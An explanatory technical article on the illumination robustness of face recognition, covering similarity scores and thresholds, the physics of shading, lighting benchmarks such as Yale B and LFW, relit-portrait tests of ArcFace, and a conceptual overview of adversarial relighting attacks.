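# Illumination robustness of face recognition and adversarial relighting attacks

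## How a face recogniser compares faces and how light changes a face image

Face recognition automatically compares face photographs to determine whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check passports, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. Lighting has been a problem from the beginning. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) quotes a 1966 text by Bledsoe, Chan and Bisson that already lists "lighting intensity and angle" among the causes of difficulty, along with head pose, expression and ageing. Early systems often needed carefully controlled lamps and a fixed pose. Today's recognisers are deep neural networks, programs with millions of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. They tolerate far more variation and score close to perfect on many standard collections of test photographs, but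 a change of light can still make them fail.

In the first figure of *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a recogniser's similarity score for one person is 0.8069 on a scale from -1 to 1. The score drops to 0.4068 when a computer recalculates the person's photograph as it would look under a different light, with the face, pose and expression unchanged. Zhang and colleagues searched for a light that would lower the score, so the example doesn't show how much an ordinary lamp would change it. Whether 0.4068 counts as a failure depends on the chosen cut-off.

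### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system enrols a known person by converting their photograph into a compact numerical record and storing it. To recognise a face, it converts a new photograph in the same way and compares the two records. The comparison may be one-to-one (verification), as when a traveller holds up a passport, or one-to-many (identification), as when an officer searches a database for an unknown face.

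The conversion starts with detection, in which a small network finds the face in the picture and marks a few landmarks on it, typically five points around the eyes, nose and mouth. In the next step, alignment, the software shifts, turns and scales the picture so that the landmarks sit in fixed positions, then crops it. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses crops of only 112 by 112 pixels, and many later systems have kept that size. Light can cause errors even at this stage, since a shadow deep enough to hide an eye can make the network misplace the landmarks, which misaligns the crop.

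The main network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers, often 512 of them. No single number stands for nose width or eye colour. Kim and colleagues point out that the network mixes every visible cue, such as scars, expression and age, into the list, so it is hard to tell what each cue contributed to a match. Traces of the lighting can get into the list the same way.

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, the system treats each as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions and measures the angle θ between the arrows. The usual similarity score is the cosine of that angle:

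s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = cos θ

Two arrows pointing in the same direction score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two pointing in opposite directions score -1, whatever their lengths. In the relighting example, the score of 0.8069 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees and 0.4068 to about 66 degrees, so the new light turned the arrow about 30 degrees further from the correct direction.

Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and declares the two images to be the same person if the score is higher. It would still accept the relit portrait at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.5 it would reject the portrait even though it shows the same person.

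### One threshold, two kinds of error

Two images of the same person form a genuine pair, and two images of different people form an impostor pair. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that a system wrongly rejects at a given threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that it wrongly accepts.

Suppose a tester has ten genuine pairs and ten impostor pairs. The genuine pairs score 0.91, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49, 0.41 and 0.33. The impostor pairs score 0.45, 0.36, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15, 0.09, 0.04, -0.02, -0.08 and -0.13. Most genuine scores are well above most impostor scores, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold classifies every pair correctly.

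| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more rightful users. The best setting depends on how serious each error is. The US standards institute NIST, which runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition, gives the example of phone unlocking, where a good trade-off might accept a random stranger once in 10,000 tries and reject the owner once in 100,000. In practice, testers fix the FMR first, often at one in 10,000 or one in a million, then find the threshold that produces it and report the FNMR at that threshold. Academic papers often report this as a "true accept rate", which is 1 minus the FNMR.

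NIST warned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) that the FMR varies with the ethnicity, age and sex of the people compared, so the same threshold can be stricter for one group than for another. False matches also become more likely as a search involves more comparisons. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a search through 10,000 strangers will produce one false match on average. Kim and colleagues searched for people in surveillance footage against a gallery of 202 that included their photographs. The right person came first in 62.0% of searches, and in 48.4% after they added 10,000 strangers to the gallery.

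Some measures describe a recogniser without fixing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of genuine pairs accepted against the share of impostor pairs accepted at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect recogniser and 0.5 for random guessing. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor pair. In the example, the genuine pair scores higher in 97 of the 100 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.97. Another measure, d-prime, is the difference between the average genuine and impostor scores, divided by their spread. With averages of 0.652 and 0.135 and a spread of about 0.18, d-prime is about 2.8.

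Suppose poor lighting lowers every genuine score by 0.10 and leaves the impostor scores unchanged. At the threshold of 0.40, the FNMR rises from 10% to 30%, so the gate wrongly refuses three times as many people. The AUC falls only from 0.97 to 0.94, and d-prime falls to about 2.3. Studies of lighting differ in which of these measures they report, and a small change in AUC can accompany a large change in errors at the threshold in use.

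### How training draws one person's images together

A recogniser learns to map images of the same person to embeddings that are close together, and images of different people to embeddings that are far apart. It learns this rather than a fixed list of names because it has to handle people who were not in its training data.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) trains on triplets, in which an image of a person must end up closer, by a set margin, to another image of the same person than to any image of somebody else. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives each person in the training set a central direction and subtracts a margin from the cosine between an image and its own person's central direction, which makes the training task harder than the real one. *ArcFace* (Deng and colleagues) adds the margin to the angle instead.

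Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.7 with its own person's centre and 0.4 with a stranger's. Without a margin, the image already counts as correct, and training pulls it only weakly towards its own centre. With a CosFace margin of 0.35 (the value that worked best when Deng and colleagues tested the method), the 0.7 counts as only 0.35, which is below the stranger's 0.4, so training keeps pulling the image towards its own centre. ArcFace's usual margin is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, so an image 30 degrees from its centre is treated as about 59 degrees away.

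None of these training rules deals with light, so any tolerance of it has to come from the training photographs, which show the same person under different lighting and require the network to place the images close together anyway. Schroff and colleagues describe their approach as purely data-driven in this respect, and they used between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. Later large public collections come mostly from the web. Networks get little training on lighting that is rare in such photographs, a gap that Zhang and colleagues set out to probe.

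In the FaceNet paper, Schroff and colleagues tested pairs of faces from PIE, a database with varied poses and lighting. They chose pairs that had been very difficult for earlier systems, and a single threshold classified all of them correctly. The threshold was a squared distance of 1.1, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). For arrows of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 - 2 cos θ, so 1.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.45. In the relighting example, the portrait's squared distance rises from 0.39 to 1.19, just past that threshold. The comparison is loose, because one trained network's threshold does not carry over exactly to another. These few pairs from one database show that a recogniser can cope with some severe lighting, but leave open how well it copes with the rest.

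### What a lamp does to a pixel

The standard starting point for reasoning about light on a face is the Lambertian model, which assumes that skin is matte and scatters light evenly in all directions. The brightness of each point in the image is then a product:

image = albedo × shading

Albedo is the share of light that a point of skin reflects, and it is a property of the person that doesn't change with the lighting. Shading depends on the light and on the surface normal, which is the direction the skin faces at that point. For a single distant lamp of strength 1, shading is the cosine of the angle between the surface normal and the direction to the lamp, or zero if the skin faces away from the lamp.

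Suppose a face has an albedo of 0.6, with one cheek turned 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right. A lamp straight in front makes an angle of 45 degrees with both cheeks. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so both have a brightness of 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.42. If the lamp moves to the far left, 90 degrees from the front, the left cheek still makes an angle of 45 degrees with it and stays at 0.42. The right cheek is now 135 degrees away from the lamp, so it gets no direct light and its brightness drops to 0.

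Under the frontal lamp, a second person with an albedo of 0.5 has a brightness of 0.35 on both cheeks. Two different people under the same lamp therefore differ in brightness by 0.07, while the same person under two lamps differs by 0.42 on one cheek. A system that compared photographs pixel by pixel would match the two different people much more readily than the two photographs of the same person.

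Different combinations of albedo and angle to the light can also produce the same pixel brightness. A brightness of 0.42 can come from skin of albedo 0.6 at 45 degrees to the lamp, or from darker skin of albedo 0.42 that faces the lamp directly. To tell such cases apart, a recogniser has to rely on the pattern across the whole face and on whatever it learned in training about how faces are shaped.

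### Nine numbers for the light

Windows, ceilings and walls usually light a face from all directions at once. A full description of this light would need a value for each direction, but a very short description is enough for matte surfaces.

Light from separate sources adds. If the frontal lamp and the left-hand lamp are both at half strength, the left cheek gets 0.21 from each and the right cheek gets 0.21 from the frontal one alone, so the brightnesses are 0.42 and 0.21. One can therefore split any lighting into simple components, work out the shading for each, and add the results. Spherical harmonics are a convenient set of components. They are fixed patterns on a sphere, running from smooth to fine, and any distribution of incoming light is a weighted sum of them, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The first nine patterns are one of degree 0, which is the same in every direction,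 three of degree 1, which rise from left to right, bottom to top, and back to front, and five of degree 2, which vary about twice as fast as those of degree 1.

One can stop at degree 2 because matte skin blurs the light. Each point collects light from the hemisphere it faces and weights each direction by the cosine of its angle to the surface normal. This multiplies the patterns of degree 0 by π, degree 1 by 2π/3, degree 2 by π/4, degree 3 by 0, and degree 4 by only -π/24. Fine detail in the surrounding light, such as the bars of a window, therefore barely affects the shading. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan (2001), in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps*, put the average error at about 8% with the first four numbers and about 1% with all nine.

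The two cheeks make a fair test, because a single lamp is the least smooth light there is. If *t* is the cosine of the angle between the surface normal and the lamp, the true shading is *t* where *t* is positive and 0 elsewhere. The best description with nine numbers replaces it by

3/32 + t/2 + 15t²/32

With the lamp at the far left, *t* is 0.71 for the left cheek and -0.71 for the right. After multiplying by the albedo of 0.6, the formula gives brightnesses of 0.41 and -0.02, compared with true values of 0.42 and 0. Four numbers would give 0.36 and -0.06. Negative brightness is impossible, but the error is small.

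Basri and Jacobs, working on recognition, also arrived at nine. *Nine Points of Light* reports their result that the images of a convex matte object under all possible lights lie close to a nine-dimensional linear space. This means that nine suitable pictures of a face in one pose can be combined to approximate nearly any other picture of it in that pose, under any lighting. This makes it manageable to relight a photograph, that is, to compute how it would look under another light. It also means that an attack on the lighting can search over just nine numbers, whereas a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 pixel values.

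### What the model leaves out

Because a face is not convex, the nose casts a shadow on the far cheek and the brow casts one into the eye sockets. A formula that uses only the surface normal at each point cannot predict these cast shadows. They matter less than one might expect, since *Nine Points of Light* notes that images with cast shadows still lie near a low-dimensional space, though one with slightly more dimensions. The formula also leaves out light that bounces between parts of the face, and the effect of nearby lamps, such as a phone screen at arm's length, which light the nose more strongly than the ears.

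Skin is not quite matte either. Sweat and grease produce highlights on the forehead and nose that shift when the camera moves, which a model that multiplies albedo by shading cannot reproduce. Some light also enters the skin, scatters and comes out a few millimetres away, which softens the edge between lit and unlit skin. Computed relighting that ignores these effects can look plausible but differ from what a camera would record under a real lamp, so results on computed images need to be checked on real ones.

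The camera's exposure also matters. It multiplies every brightness by the same factor, which a network could learn to ignore if the sensor had no limits. But the sensor clips, recording any value above 1 as 1. Tripling the exposure for the two people with cheeks at 0.42 and 0.35 raises the values to 1.27 and 1.06, and the sensor records both as 1. Cutting the exposure to a hundredth instead makes both cheeks round to level 1 in an ordinary photograph with brightness levels from 0 to 255. In both cases the difference between the two cheeks is lost, and no later correction can restore it. Because this makes two strangers look more alike, bad exposure could in principle raise the score of an impostor pair as well as lower that of a genuine one.

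### Chance light and chosen light

This section has so far considered incidental lighting. Security researchers also study light chosen deliberately to cause errors, and they take their terms from general research on attacks against neural networks.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, using optimisation, to make a model err. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) divide such attacks on face recognition into digital and physical ones. A digital attack changes the image file after the camera has taken it, typically by adding noise too faint for people to notice. A physical attack changes something in front of the camera. A digital attacker needs a way to feed the altered file into the system, while someone who holds up an altered photograph may have to pass liveness detection, a check that a live person, rather than a photo, screen or mask, is in front of the camera.

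An attacker may aim to dodge or to impersonate. Dodging means not being matched to oneself, which in a one-to-one check requires a false non-match. Impersonation means being matched to a chosen other person, which requires a false match with that person and is usually harder. The fall from 0.8069 to 0.4068 is a case of dodging.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model and can calculate exactly how each change to the input affects the score. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on another model and tries it on the target, hoping the two share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, computed relit faces against FaceNet and tested them on ArcFace and CosFace. Vendors seldom publish their networks, so transfer attacks are often more realistic against deployed products. A line of research,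 including *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters Augmentation* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025), tries to make altered images transfer better.

The same recogniser can look robust when lighting varies by chance and fragile when an attacker chooses the light. Suppose a system accepts a genuine pair under 98 of 100 possible lights. If each light is equally likely, the system wrongly rejects the pair 2% of the time. If an attacker knows which two lights fail and can produce one of them, it rejects the pair every time. Measurements on everyday photographs are evidence about the failure rate under chance lighting, while a successful attack shows only that at least one bad light exists, not how often people would encounter it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also relit their faces with lights drawn at random from the same permitted range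 as the chosen ones, so the gap between the two results measures the effect of choosing the light.

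## The Extended Yale B photographs and the web-photo benchmarks

Researchers measure how lighting affects face recognition either by photographing a few volunteers in a laboratory and changing only the lamps, or by gathering thousands of photographs from the web, where lighting varies along with pose, age and camera. A recogniser can score 99% on web photographs and fail on laboratory ones, partly because of the physics of matte surfaces and partly because of the kind of photograph people put online.

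### Thirty-eight faces and 64 lamps

The best-known laboratory set is the Extended Yale Face Database B, which shows 38 people under 64 lights. The lights were flash lamps mounted on a dome and fired in quick succession, so pose and expression hardly change from one picture to the next. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel, 2016) describes the usual practice of sorting the frontal photographs, about 2,400 in all, into five subsets by the angle between the lamp and the camera's axis. Subset 1 covers the seven lights less than 12 degrees from the axis. Subset 2 has 12 lights at 20 to 25 degrees, subset 3 has 12 at 35 to 50 degrees, and subset 4 has 14 at 60 to 77 degrees. Subset 5 has the other 19 lights, which are more than 77 degrees off the axis, so they shine from beside, above or even behind the face and leave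 much of it black.

The usual test enrols each person with the evenly lit photographs of subset 1, and a program must then identify them in photographs from the other subsets. Since the people, pose and camera stay the same, a loss of accuracy from one subset to the next comes from the light. But the set has only 38 people, so a random guess is right 2.6% of the time, and picking out one of them is far easier than searching a police database.

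Carnegie Mellon University's PIE database (for pose, illumination and expression) has 41,368 photographs of 68 people, in 13 poses, under 43 lighting conditions and with four expressions. Its successor, Multi-PIE, covers 337 people, 15 camera positions and 19 lighting conditions.

Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) found that changing the lighting can alter a photograph of a face more than changing the person does, as happened with the two cheeks in the worked example above. Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2022) repeat the finding in *Local Sliced-Wasserstein Feature Sets for Illumination-invariant Face Recognition* and illustrate it with one Yale B face, whose distribution of pixel brightness changes drastically between subsets.

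### Why no formula can cancel the light

*In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves that no function of an image can distinguish matte (Lambertian) objects while ignoring the lighting. If faces are treated as matte, a recognition system therefore cannot remove the effect of lighting by computing a quantity that depends only on the face. The paper defines an illumination invariant as a function that gives the same value for every picture of an object, whatever the light. It shows that any such function must also give the same value for all matte objects, even if the only lights allowed are single distant lamps.

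The proof uses the fact that any two pictures, even of different people, could be photographs of the same matte object under two different lamps. An invariant must therefore have the same value for both pictures. Since this holds for any two pictures, the invariant has the same value for every picture.

It remains to find the object, which means finding its shape and its albedo at every point. Call the two pictures A and B. Suppose that the lamp for picture A stands far to the right of the object and the lamp for picture B stands at the camera, both with strength 1. At each pixel, both brightnesses equal the albedo times a shading term, so dividing one by the other removes the albedo:

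A / B = the slope at which the surface falls away towards the right

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.3 in picture A and 0.4 in picture B, the surface there has a slope of 0.75, a tilt of about 37 degrees. The shading is then 0.6 under the right-hand lamp and 0.8 under the frontal one, so an albedo of 0.5 gives exactly 0.3 and 0.4. Repeating this for every pixel and adding up the slopes along each row gives the height of the surface. The surface falls towards the right everywhere, so no part of it casts a shadow on another. If an albedo comes out above 1, stronger lamps bring it back into range.

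The result is an object that looks like Alice under one lamp and like Bob under the other. For lamps in other positions the condition becomes

(A **l** − B **s**) · **n** = 0

where **s** and **l** are the lamp directions, scaled by strength, and **n** is the surface normal. Chen and colleagues show that this equation has a smooth, shadow-free solution for almost any pair of lamps, as long as no pixel is completely black. They also extend the theorem to light that bounces between parts of the object, provided the function is continuous. The computer-vision researchers Ho and Kriegman call the absence of invariants surprising.

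If the two portraits are about equally bright, the proof constructs a surface that looks nothing like a real head. Its slope is close to 1 everywhere, so it is a ramp roughly as deep as the picture is wide, with a blend of both faces painted on it. The theorem rules out certainty for someone who must consider every possible matte object, but someone who knows what heads usually look like may still be able to make a good guess. Chen and colleagues say that the existence of invariants depends on which objects and lights one admits. Two years earlier, *Comparing images under variable illumination* (Jacobs, Belhumeur and Basri, 1998) had also found that hard constraints cannot settle whether two images show the same object under different lights.

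Chen and colleagues therefore used the direction of the image gradient, the direction in which brightness rises fastest at a pixel, because it usually stays much the same when the lighting changes. On a flat painted surface, the paint determines this direction, so it is the same under any lamp. At the edge of an eyebrow, for example, brightness rises from the hair to the skin. On a bare curved surface such as a cheek, the direction depends on the lamp but tends to lie along the direction of strongest curvature.

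"In Search of Illumination Invariants" measured how gradient directions vary with light, using more than 20 million samples from 1,280 photographs of 20 objects, including folded cloth, cups, plants and a computer keyboard. It then used these statistics to recognize 10 people under 45 lights, with one frontally lit photograph enrolled per person. With the lamp 50 to 77 degrees off the camera axis, the gradient method was wrong in 1.4% of cases, compared with 65.0% for plain correlation of pixel values. Ten people in a fixed pose make an easy test, but it is striking that the method did so well with statistics from objects such as cups and cloth.

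A deep recogniser relies on the same kind of regularities but learns them from its training photographs, so it is not guaranteed to handle lighting that is rare in those photographs.

### VGG-Face and Lightened CNN in 2016

Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel tested this with two public networks. VGG-Face was trained on 2.6 million web images of 2,622 people, and Lightened CNN, a much smaller network, on 493,456 images of 10,575 people. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the standard benchmark of web photographs at the time, VGG-Face scored 98.95% and the two versions of Lightened CNN scored 98.13% and 97.77%.

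Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel used the networks unmodified. They computed an embedding for each photograph and gave each test photograph the name of the enrolled photograph with the highest cosine similarity. On CMU PIE, with one frontally lit photograph enrolled per person and 20 differently lit ones to recognise, VGG-Face was right 93.16% of the time and Lightened CNN 20.51%. This gap of more than 70 percentage points compares with about one point on LFW.

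On Yale B, with subset 1 enrolled, the percentages of photographs correctly named were as follows.

| Subset | Lamp angle | VGG-Face | VGG-Face, wider crop | VGG-Face, lighting corrected first | Lightened CNN (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20–25° | 100 | 100 | – | 82.43 |
| 3 | 35–50° | 88.38 | 94.52 | – | 18.42 |
| 4 | 60–77° | 46.62 | 56.58 | 71.80 | 8.46 |
| 5 | over 77° | 13.85 | 27.56 | 73.82 | 4.29 |

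VGG-Face made no mistakes under mild side light but was wrong six times out of seven under the most extreme lighting, where Lightened CNN was little more accurate than chance. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel attribute the drop in accuracy to the training data. Both networks had learned mainly from web photos of celebrities, which usually have fairly good lighting, so neither had learned to handle strong shadows.

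The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, since nobody retrained the networks on harshly lit faces to see whether the errors went away. Part of the loss also has other causes. Accuracy on subset 5 doubled when the crop included the whole head, as in VGG-Face's training pictures. Lightened CNN already made errors in subset 2, where the light is nearly frontal, so something other than shadow must have caused them.

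Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel evened out the lighting and raised the contrast with a standard procedure before passing the photographs to VGG-Face, and its accuracy on subset 5 rose from 13.85% to 73.82%. The dark photographs therefore still contained enough detail to identify most of the people, but the network could not use that detail until the correction made the photographs more like its training images.

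### What later Yale B scores mean

These results are ten years old. Scores on Yale B have since risen to almost 100%, but most of the programs that score this high are not deep recognisers.

Zhuang and colleagues cut each photograph into small patches and assume that a new light changes a patch from I(x) to αI(x) + β + **b**·x, where x is the position within the patch. Here α changes the contrast, β changes the brightness, and **b** adds a gradual ramp of light, as a lamp at an angle does. Each image gradient **g** becomes α**g** + **b**, so all the gradients in a patch are scaled and shifted in the same way. The program looks for the person whose gradients fit after such a change. With 11 mildly lit photographs enrolled per person, it identified 94.4% of faces correctly under the most extreme lights, which were more than 95 degrees to the side or directly overhead. With one enrolled photograph,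 it identified 91.8% correctly.

Three neural networks that Zhuang and colleagues trained for comparison scored between 2.4% and 4.0% on the same extreme photographs. Adding artificially altered copies of the training photographs raised the scores to between 14.8% and 26.9%. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the networks had too few training images. They were trained on 11 photographs of each of 38 people, whereas a working recogniser is trained on millions. The low scores are evidence about learning from very little data and do not measure how often ArcFace or its successors fail.

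Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) reported even higher accuracy in *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression*. Their method describes a face by the directions of its edges and by its local curvature, then expresses a test photograph as a combination of enrolled ones. With subset 1 enrolled, it recognised 99.8% of subset 4 and 99.3% of subset 5.

These methods do much worse on datasets other than Yale B. Li and colleagues tested theirs on 100 people from LFW, with four photographs of each enrolled and two to recognise, and it identified only 74.5% correctly. Zhuang and colleagues scored between 42.2% and 50.2% on CAS-PEAL, a Chinese laboratory set, with 233 people and one normally lit photograph of each. A method can do very well on Yale B while assuming a fixed pose and a small group of known people, so a high score there is weak evidence that it will work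 elsewhere.

*EventFace* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent measurement on an ordinary recogniser, though its main subject is a different sensor, the event camera. An event camera records changes at each pixel instead of full pictures. A pixel reports a change whenever its brightness rises or falls by more than a set proportion, so the camera still works in very dim or uneven light. To compare it with a normal camera, Meng and colleagues recorded 11 people with both cameras side by side, in dim light and in light from one side, and matched the recordings against others made under standard indoor lighting.

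For ordinary colour images, genuine pairs had an average similarity score of 0.2659 and impostor pairs 0.1410. For the event camera, the averages were 0.5143 and 0.1485. A threshold of 0.3 would reject a colour pair with the average genuine score, and a threshold low enough to accept it would also accept many impostor pairs, because the two groups of colour scores overlap heavily. In one side-lit example, colour images of the same person scored 0.1635, barely above the impostor average, while the event recordings scored 0.7227.

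The 0.1635 comes from a single example, and the averages combine side-lit images with nearly dark ones, so the study does not show how often side light alone breaks a match. Eleven people are also too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the study shows that ordinary face recognition on colour images in 2026 can lose nearly all of its margin when the light is bad enough.

### What LFW and IJB-C measure

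LFW contains 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, only about 1,680 of whom appear more than once. The standard test uses 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person twice, and the score is the share of pairs that a recogniser classifies correctly. Kim and colleagues describe these scores as close to saturation, often above 99%. AdaFace, a recent recogniser, scores 99.83%, or about 10 mistakes.

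A score like this barely measures performance under rare lighting, because it weights each kind of lighting by how often it occurs in the collection. If 30 of the 6,000 pairs included a face lit harshly from one side, a recogniser that got a third of those wrong and every other pair right would make 10 mistakes and score 99.83%, the same as AdaFace.

Harsh lighting is probably rare in web collections. Press photographers choose their light or bring a flash, editors pick the clearest frame, and people seldom upload a picture with half their face in deep shadow. LFW also includes only faces that an automatic detector of the time had found, which excluded some of the worst-lit faces.

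IJB-C, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored, is harder. It has about 138,000 images and 11,000 videos of 3,531 people, with large differences in pose, lighting and image quality. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, at an FMR of one in 10,000, ArcFace trained on 5.8 million images accepts 96.03% of genuine pairs, an FNMR of about 4%. The best entry, UniTSFace trained on 42 million images, accepts 97.99%, an FNMR of about 2%. Kim and colleagues found that the benefit of extra training data levels off at around this size.

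IJB-C hides some of the effect of lighting because it compares templates, each of which may combine several photographs or video frames of a person into one embedding. Many systems give blurred or poorly exposed frames less weight, so one good frame can make up for several bad ones. But a system trying to identify a traveller at a gate, or a suspect in a single still, may have no good frame to use.

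Kim and colleagues note that test collections such as LFW and IJB-C come from the public web, like the large training sets, and that researchers therefore have to keep the same people from appearing in both. Even then, the training and test pictures share the same photographic habits. If side-lit faces are scarce in the training pictures because few people publish them, they will be scarce in the test pictures too, and the benchmark will not reveal the gap in the training data.

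Scores fall sharply on pictures that were not selected for quality. TinyFace consists of faces cropped from crowded scenes, averaging 20 by 16 pixels, and the best recogniser in Kim and colleagues' comparison ranks the right person first in 75.80% of searches. Low resolution probably accounts for most of that drop, so TinyFace is little help in isolating the effect of lighting.

### Brightness and contrast changed on purpose

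Web benchmarks contain few badly lit photographs, and one way around this is to alter their photographs in a controlled way. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied 20 kinds of damage to LFW, including blur, fog, noise and changes of brightness and contrast, each at five levels of severity. It then tested 19 openly available recognisers on the altered photographs. The scores below are percentages of pairs classified correctly, averaged over the five levels.

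| Recogniser | Original LFW | Brightness changed | Contrast changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83 | 99.73 | 99.10 |
| ElasticFace | 99.80 | 99.70 | 95.51 |
| TopoFR | 99.78 | 99.50 | 94.75 |
| ArcFace | 99.50 | 99.05 | 92.92 |
| MobileNet | 99.40 | 98.29 | 84.07 |
| FaceNet | 99.23 | 98.20 | 84.64 |

Changes in brightness do little harm to the better recognisers. ArcFace's errors nearly double, but only from 0.50% to 0.95% of pairs. Changes in contrast do much more harm, and they reveal differences between recognisers that score almost the same on LFW. AdaFace and TopoFR differ in accuracy by 0.05 points on the original photographs, but when the contrast is altered, TopoFR makes almost six times as many errors as AdaFace. Kang and colleagues conclude that a recogniser's accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to how well it handles damaged ones.

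Kang and colleagues aligned the faces before corrupting the images, so the 19 open recognisers never had to find faces in corrupted ones. Commercial services do their own detection, and the team tested three of them, from the Chinese companies Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent. The services correctly classified 97.71%, 96.25% and 98.93% of the samples, respectively, when the brightness was changed, and 64.86%, 79.03% and 94.78% when the contrast was changed.

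Most of Aliyun's losses were refusals. It rejected 35.01% of the contrast-altered samples, and of those it accepted it got 99.79% right, slightly more than on the original photographs. Accuracy on the accepted samples alone therefore misses the harm done by contrast changes. A refusal matters more to an investigator with only one photograph than to a phone owner, who can move to better light and try again. Kang and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each set of images. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance, so error rates in use could be higher.

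Changing the brightness or contrast affects the whole picture uniformly, as a wrong exposure does. In the patch model of Zhuang and colleagues, this change involves α and β but not **b**, the ramp of light that a lamp at an angle produces. Unless pixels clip, it also preserves the direction of every image gradient, the cue that Chen and colleagues found useful. The test therefore provides little evidence about side lighting, which researchers have examined separately by relighting portraits on a computer.

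Changing only a photograph's brightness also understates the effect of real darkness. When few photons reach a sensor, their random arrival produces grain known as shot noise. AdaFace lost only 0.10 points when Kang and colleagues changed the brightness, but it fell from 99.83% to 86.70% when they added simulated shot noise. A photograph taken in a dark room is both dim and noisy. Under the dimmest light that Meng and colleagues used, where the colour image was almost entirely black, one genuine pair scored 0.0421.

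## ArcFace tested and retrained on relit portraits

Few public collections combine many people with many lamp positions, so researchers have also tested recognisers on relit portraits. Varkarakis, Yao and Corcoran (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Neural Face Authentication in the Wild*, relit about 28,000 celebrity portraits from four directions and measured how often ArcFace still matched each person to an unaltered photograph. Light from below reduced matches the most. Retraining the network on relit portraits recovered most of the lost matches. They wanted a recogniser that could run on a small household device without a separate step to correct the lighting. How far the results apply to real lamps depends on how well the relighting program imitates them.

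### How DPR relights a photograph

The program is called DPR, for deep portrait relighting, and Zhou, Hadap and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Deep Single-Image Portrait Relighting*. It starts from the Lambertian model, in which the albedo cancels out between two images of the same face, so that

new image = old image × (new shading / old shading)

The program therefore needs the shape of the face, the old light and the new light, but not the colour of the skin. The face in the earlier example has an albedo of 0.6. With a lamp straight in front, both cheeks have a shading of 0.71 and a brightness of 0.42. If half of the lamp's strength moves to the far left, the shading stays at 0.71 on the left cheek and falls to 0.35 on the right. The ratios of new to old shading are 1 and 0.5, so the new brightnesses are 0.42 and 0.21. The same ratios would relight a person with an albedo of 0.5.

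Estimating the shape and the original light from one photograph is the hard part. Zhou and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional face model to each portrait to get the surface normals, then stretched the normals to line up with the eyes, nose and mouth in the picture. A network estimated the original light as nine spherical harmonic coefficients. They did this for 27,627 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a set of sharp celebrity photographs, and applied the formula to each with five new lights, producing 138,135 relit images. Where the normals were slightly out of place, the formula left ghostly outlines around the nose and false highlights at the corners of the mouth.

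Zhou and colleagues then trained a neural network to do the same job with fewer flaws. The network takes a portrait and the nine numbers that describe the desired lighting. Its first half compresses the portrait into two groups of features, one for the face and one for the lighting. Its second half rebuilds the portrait from the face features and the new lighting. Training penalizes the network when its output differs from the formula's image, when a second network can distinguish small patches of the output from real photographs, and when the face features change although only the lighting has changed.

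The penalty for unrealistic patches made the pictures look better but reduced their accuracy. In a test on Multi-PIE, which has real photographs to compare the relit faces with, it raised the average squared error from 0.00504 to 0.00658. Adding the penalty on face features brought the error down to 0.00590. A relit portrait can look convincing and still differ from a real photograph in details that a recogniser uses. The network also learned from a formula that leaves out cast shadows, so a low lamp in DPR does not throw the nose's shadow up towards the eyes.

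### Accept rates under four lights

Varkarakis and colleagues used DPR to relight all 30,000 portraits in CelebA-HQ, which show about 6,000 people, from the left, the right, above and below. They used a public ArcFace model and kept 8,654 photographs of about 2,000 people for testing. These photographs gave about 31,000 genuine pairs, and the researchers drew an equal number of impostor pairs at random. They replaced one photograph in each pair with its relit version, much as a passport gate compares a good passport photograph with a badly lit traveller. The rates below are for an FMR of one in 10,000.

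| Light on one photograph of each pair | Genuine pairs accepted | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 1% |
| From above | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| From the right | 86% | 14% |
| From the left | 85% | 15% |
| From below | 72.5% | 27.5% |

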